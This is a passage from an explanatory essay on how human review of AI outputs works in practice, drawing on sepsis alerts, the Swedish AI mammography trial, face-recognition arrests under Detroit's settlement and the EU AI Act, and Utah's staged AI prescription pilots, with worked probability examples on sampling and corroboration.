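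However, the software may be less independent of the clinicians than it appears. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the headline performance of the first version of Epic's model fell from 87% to 63% when researchers restricted it to data from before anyone suspected sepsis. It fell to 53% when they used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of what the model had detected was the doctors' suspicion. A doctor counts the same evidence twice if they order a culture and then feel more certain because an alert arrives an hour later.

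The second version does much better on this point. Wong and colleagues measured how well it ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only the risk scores it gave before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Another difficulty is how the study defined a true alert. It counted patients as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ damage, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, it can end up counted as true partly because of that response, even when the patient has no infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, so the effect is probably small. Glucose alarms don't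 have this problem, because a fingerstick reads the same whether or not the wearer believed the alarm.

### Whether patients do better

Boussina and colleagues compared patients with sepsis before and after two hospitals began using COMPOSER. In the five months after, 9.5% died in hospital, against a forecast of 11.4% without the model. Mortality had been 10.3% before, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers didn't count the patients without sepsis who got antibiotics they didn't need, which is the harm that a confirming check is supposed to prevent.

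*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The alerts may not account for all of that difference, because wards with enough staff to answer them promptly probably give better care in other ways too. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one at a single centre in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care.

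Some hospitals no longer require anyone to confirm an alert before the rapid response team sets out. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that calls the team automatically when software predicts that a patient is deteriorating. The team went out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This is an association, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Still, the arrangement makes sense for the same reason as eating sugar before testing. A patient may die if the team arrives late, which is worse than losing some staff time to an unneeded visit, and the team can examine the patient on arrival.

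### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for human review comes from a breast-screening trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains how the reading worked.

The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see from the start. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. The software separately flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the flag was an obvious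 false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

An analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how the radiologists spent their time. The last column uses Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and it counts both readers for examinations with a score of 10.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
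|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | About half an hour |

Under the usual system, every examination gets two readings. The trial removed the second reading where it was least likely to find anything and kept it for the group in which one examination in 14 contained a cancer. The amount of checking therefore depended on the risk, unlike under a rule that requires the same check after every warning.

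The full results favored AI-supported screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that it found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for the usual reading, and required 44.2% fewer readings. The false-positive rates were almost the same. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then counted the interval cancers, which are found between screenings. With these included, radiologists with AI had detected 80.5% of all cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

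Most of that improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, not from preventing interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the reading could be halved without worse results, and it showed that it could.

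### Why human review worked there

The radiologists overruled many of the software's warnings. It flagged 490 of the first 40,000 women in its group as extra high risk. Despite the instruction to recall these women, radiologists recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased total recalls by about a third. The early results can't show how many of the other 301 women had a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but the later count of interval cancers doesn't suggest there were many.

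The radiologists' experience probably helped. Fifteen of the 16 had more than two years in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Dratsch and colleagues had found that even very experienced readers followed many wrong suggestions, but nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of their experiment were wrong, and the readers had just seen ten right ones in a row. Those readers also had to choose a category while looking at the AI's choice, whereas the Swedish software gave a level of risk and the radiologist decided what the image showed.

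Reading a mammogram takes little more than a minute, but it isn't an independent check, because the radiologist and the software analyse the same picture. Looking first without the software's marks helps a little, though the radiologist already knows its score. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score deliberately, so that a high score would make them more suspicious and a low score less so. They regarded the resulting bias as useful as long as the scores were accurate.

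The independent evidence came from reported symptoms and further tests. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms that the woman had reported, such as a lump, which the software had no information about. Recalled women also had further assessment, with a laboratory examination of tissue to establish whether they had cancer. A biopsy is slow, costly and unpleasant, but far more decisive than another look at the images. The radiologist reads the images to decide who should have one.

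The filter protects only the women it sends on. If the software gives a cancer a score of 2 and the single radiologist therefore looks less carefully and misses it, no biopsy follows and the mistake may not be found for two years. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely on the software too much once it has a reputation for safety. The trial's radiologists were using it for the first time, so their vigilance may not last.

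The trial also compared two whole systems, so it can't show whether the result came from the readings without marks, the radiologists' experience or very good software. It had no group in which the software decided alone.

Pathologists in a 2026 trial also rejected most of the errors they saw. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. One might have expected errors this rare to make the pathologists more complacent. They may have been more careful than on an ordinary working day, but so may the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues misled.

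*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, tested for signs that doctors had copied a language model's assessment into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but the notes could look this way whether doctors checked the chatbot's assessment carefully or never read it.

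### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

A common proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Chanda's doctors did this, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show how many more they might have given up. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues (unconnected with the survey of diabetes alarms) that compared the two orders. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources in both orders, but neither order was automatically better than the AI alone. The order may matter less than whether the doctor has a good reason to prefer one answer to the other.

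Explanations of AI advice have been disappointing. *AI Consilium* cites two experiments. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't remove the effect. In the other, by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so a persuasive one can make a mistake harder to see. It is useful if it points to something the reader can verify, such as a potassium result in the chart, and much less useful if it only restates the conclusion.

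Displaying the AI's confidence would in principle help clinicians decide which answers to check, as long as the AI is more often right when it is more confident. The Swedish risk score did something like this, and the cancers were heavily concentrated among the high scores. COMPOSER instead used its uncertainty to withhold alerts about patients unlike those in its training data. This reduces false alarms, but nurses must then notice sepsis unaided in the patients the software is least able to assess.

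Making verification easier has a better rationale. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. This fits the experiments on automation, where students checked most alarms when a check took eight seconds. But easier checks are often less independent. CORA's citations saved doctors a search, but CORA had selected the evidence.

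Doctors do seem to think of checking when a simple physical test is available. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an American alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and their most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would repeat the measurement. Another cuff reading takes a couple of minutes and doesn't depend on the software's recommendation, so it is probably the closest equivalent to a fingerstick in any of these studies. However, those 283 responses show only what the doctors intended to do.

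## Rules that require a human to confirm an AI output

Doctors can usually decide whether to check an AI system's advice, but in some other settings a law, court settlement or agreement with a regulator requires a person to confirm the output. How much this requirement protects anyone depends mainly on what evidence that person has to consult and whether anyone can tell afterwards that they did.

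### Two people to verify a face match

The European Union's AI Act has an unusually specific rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database of photographs. Article 14(5) prohibits an organisation from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

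The rule is law, but nobody has to follow it yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment, which took effect six days before then, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the Act's general requirements on human oversight start on 2 August 2028, according to an annotated copy of *Article 14*.

There is also a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which EU or national law can exempt if it treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate. An exemption makes sense when delay is dangerous, for example if a camera picks out a man who may be about to attack someone and only one trained officer is on duty. It is much harder to justify when police plan an arrest days ahead and a false match can put an innocent person in a cell.

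Article 14(5) doesn't specify what the two people must compare the match with. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Two colleagues could therefore satisfy the rule by looking in turn at the same pair of photographs.

In the earlier example of two-person crews, each person missed 20% of failures, but together they missed only 4%, as long as neither relaxed. Two people reviewing face matches may do much worse, because some faces are much harder to tell apart than others. If a fifth of the false matches are close lookalikes that fool 90% of reviewers, and the rest fool only 2.5%, each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches, and about 16% get past both. The second reviewer then catches few of the first reviewer's mistakes, even if the two never speak to each other.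 Face-recognition software makes close lookalikes more likely, because it searches a large database for the most similar faces.

Article 12 of the Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match. An inspector couldn't tell from the names whether those people had studied the photographs or just clicked to confirm.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of this tendency. Awareness may not prevent it, since many doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even after training on how to evaluate AI output.

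*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, a 2025 position paper, describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that two trained people are scheduled to work. A regulator could test whether they catch errors by adding known false matches to their work and counting how many they reject.

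### Treating a match as a lead

Many American police departments have a policy that lets officers use a face match as a lead but requires evidence from outside the photographs to connect the person to the crime before an arrest.

Detroit has one of the strictest such rules, which it adopted after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. A video showed a man stealing watches from an expensive shop, and Michigan's face-recognition software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained state examiner compared the faces closely and still wrongly picked Williams. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes the examiner's later testimony, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern". The testimony also covered the lips, the cheeks and the whites of the eyes.

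Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) allows Detroit police to use the software only to investigate serious violent crimes and home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the first examiner's choice, and all three must sign.

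The detective then gets a report stating in capital letters that the match is not a positive identification. The report must describe anything that makes the picture unreliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face. It must also give the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software picks out only the oldest, the detective has good reason to doubt the match.

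Before an arrest, the detective needs "additional independent reliable evidence" and written approval from two commanding officers. The form has boxes for DNA and fingerprint matches, phone and social media records, and witness statements. A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

The extra evidence probably matters more than the extra signatures. Detroit police created a policy requiring three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest, according to a department statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The sign-offs were probably in place by February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, whose arrest the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia lists as wrongful.

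The settlement also required an audit of past arrests that followed a face match, going back to 2017. If auditors found an arrest made without independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. The department must now report to the city's police board each week how many searches it ran and how many produced a lead. It doesn't have to report how many leads turned out to be wrong, so nobody can work out the positive predictive value of a Detroit match.

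That value could be low even with excellent software, because any match is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database. If only half of culprits had one and examiners named somebody after every search, at least half of the leads would be false. Examiners can reduce the problem by reporting that they found nobody, which Detroit's procedure allows.

### Why a photo line-up doesn't confirm a match

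In a photo line-up, a witness tries to pick out the culprit from pictures of the suspect and several other people, known as fillers. The software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, and the witness is judging the same resemblance, so the line-up is not an independent check, even though the witness's memory has nothing to do with the software. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that the AI may have found someone whom many people couldn't distinguish from the real culprit, so "of course they're going to pick him."

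Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that before the line-up there is a 50% chance the suspect is guilty, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip, an innocent suspect has no special resemblance to the culprit, so a witness might pick him only 10% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86%.

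Now suppose that police found him through a face search, and that witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. Being picked raises the chance of guilt only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55%. These figures are illustrative, but in such a case the detective learns almost nothing from the witness while believing that two sources agree. The same problem arises with glucose monitors when a sensor is calibrated with a bad strip and another strip from the same tub seems to confirm its false alarm.

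Running the line-up more carefully only partly helps. In Detroit, an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, which prevents hints. The line-up can't include the picture the search produced, but a different picture of the same man will still look like the culprit. Police could look for fillers who resemble the culprit just as closely, but Detroit tells officers to avoid near-doubles of the suspect, and even a witness with a good memory might be unable to choose among six near-doubles.

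The settlement therefore requires reliable independent evidence against the suspect before a photo line-up. The witness must also have seen the culprit in person, since someone who has only watched the video would be comparing the same images as the software. Even then, police can't arrest the suspect based on the match and the line-up alone. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to line-ups based only on a face match. ACLU lawyers represented Williams, so the organisation isn't a neutral source, but its explanation fits what Wells describes.

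### Arrests without corroboration

The Washington Post investigated whether police follow such rules. It identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Fifteen of those 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

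This means about two-thirds of the departments broke the standard, not that two-thirds of the arrests did. Departments that keep detailed records may also differ from those that don't. An arrest without corroboration isn't always a mistake. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft. But the Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests after a face match, and in every one police had not independently connected the person to the crime.

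Christopher Gatlin was one of the eight. After two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurred image of one attacker through face-recognition software. The attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. Gatlin was among the results. Local policy barred officers from using a match as the sole basis for any decision.

Eight months after the attack, police showed the guard a photo line-up. He had a brain injury from the beating and told them he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's picture aside and pointed to another man. An officer then encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped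 the charges.

The detective had technically done a second check. The guard's first answer was useful evidence against the match, but police kept going until they got a different one. Someone wearing a glucose monitor could similarly repeat a fingerstick until the meter agrees with the sensor, although each repeat would at least test a fresh drop of blood.

Corroborating a match can be much harder than doing a fingerstick. A wearer with a meter nearly always gets a result, while a detective may find no other evidence. Obeying the rule then means leaving the crime unsolved, which gives the detective a strong reason to break it. If the match is wrong, *F*, the harm from acting on a false alarm, falls on the suspect, who may be jailed, and not on the detective. There was also little urgency in Gatlin's case to justify acting before corroborating the match, since the attack was already eight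 months old.

The case of Jason Vernau, a Miami businessman, shows why the source of the evidence matters. Police accused him of cashing a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 after running an image from a bank camera through face recognition. The software identified him correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau was there to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500. Two people could have compared the faces as carefully as Article 14(5) requires and confirmed the match, because it was correct. Checking the time of the transaction or his bank records would have cleared him.

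Police must also be willing to believe the evidence they find. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery after a facial recognition match, even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another possible suspect. The town later paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

### Utah's staged review

Utah is testing a rule that becomes less strict over time. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the physicians' role changes.

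| Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, with two physicians reviewing independently | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | Every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Afterwards |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the middle stage covers roughly 500 more patients, which would bring the total to about 600. To reach each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also send the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and their outcomes.

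Checking most at the start makes sense because that is when people know least about how the AI performs on real patients. The stakes are fairly low, since the AI prescribes only treatments that go on the skin and passes anything else to a clinician. Regulators also relaxed the glucose rules over time, but Utah's pilot has had conditions for relaxing its checks from the outset.

Those conditions make it less likely that a poor system will pass by luck. If physicians would disagree with 10% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the chance of their agreeing with at least 95 of the first 100 is only about 6%. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians review a prescription the AI has already written. If they tend to go along with it, their agreement will be high even when the AI is wrong. A stricter test would have them write their own prescription first, then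 compare the two.

Utah used a similar design in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with the physicians after five months. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were employed by Doctronic, which presumably wants to reach the cheaper stages. The state has sensibly begun an independent review.

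Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to the staged design itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), its reply to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce defends each agreement as a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely. The disagreement may grow because, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026), Utah's newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without any human review.

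### What a sample can find

Whether occasional review is enough depends partly on how many cases the physicians look at. Let *e* be the share of prescriptions that are wrong and *n* the number in a random sample. The chance that any one prescription is right is 1 − *e*, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

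If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician reviews 50, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | 10 reviewed | 50 reviewed | 100 reviewed | 500 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

The full reviews of the first 500 patients in Nolla's pilot would almost certainly have included a type of error that affects one prescription in 100, but probably not one that affects one in 1,000. If an error that rare does serious harm, "zero serious adverse events" among 500 patients is only mildly reassuring.

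Suppose the AI later writes 500 prescriptions a month and 1% of them, or five, are wrong. A 10% sample is 50 prescriptions a month, which contain half an error on average. A sample needs about 300 prescriptions, or six months of reviews, to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. By then, about 30 patients would have had a wrong prescription.

Physicians also have to recognise the errors they see. If they recognise 70% of them, the 39% chance falls to about 30%. The formula also applies only if errors are unrelated. If the AI goes wrong mainly for patients with an uncommon skin condition, a random sample may include hardly any of those patients.

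Sampling is much better at detecting a large change in the error rate. If a software update raised the rate from 1% to 5%, the next monthly sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including an error. A scheduled fingerstick similarly helps detect a large change in a glucose sensor's accuracy.

Nolla's plan to review every side effect and escalation should help more than a bigger random sample. Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, it directs physicians to the cases where they are most likely to find something. Patients also have weekly check-ins, so the company should hear about many treatments that aren't working. An error that causes no complaint can still be missed, for example if a cream improves a rash enough to hide that the rash isn't acne.

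### When the result doesn't reach the people who act

A correct check helps only if someone acts on the result. In October 2025, an AI system raised a gun alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Reviewers reportedly cancelled it, but police still came. If that account is right, the reviewers did what a confirmation rule would require, and anyone reviewing only a log of their decisions would have counted the case as a success.

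People who manage their own glucose don't face this problem, because the person who reads the meter also decides whether to eat sugar. When one person checks and another acts, the harm from a lost message depends on whether the action goes ahead without it. Detroit's detectives can't make an arrest until they have written approval, so a lost approval only delays them. At the school, the response seems to have gone ahead unless somebody stopped it, so a lost cancellation could send armed officers to a false alarm.

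Calling the police at once may still be the right policy for a possible gun, because people could die during the wait for a reviewer if the alert is real. But if a reviewer cancels the alert, the cancellation has to go to everyone who received the alert, including anyone who passed it on, and the reviewers need to know that the officers on their way have received the cancellation.
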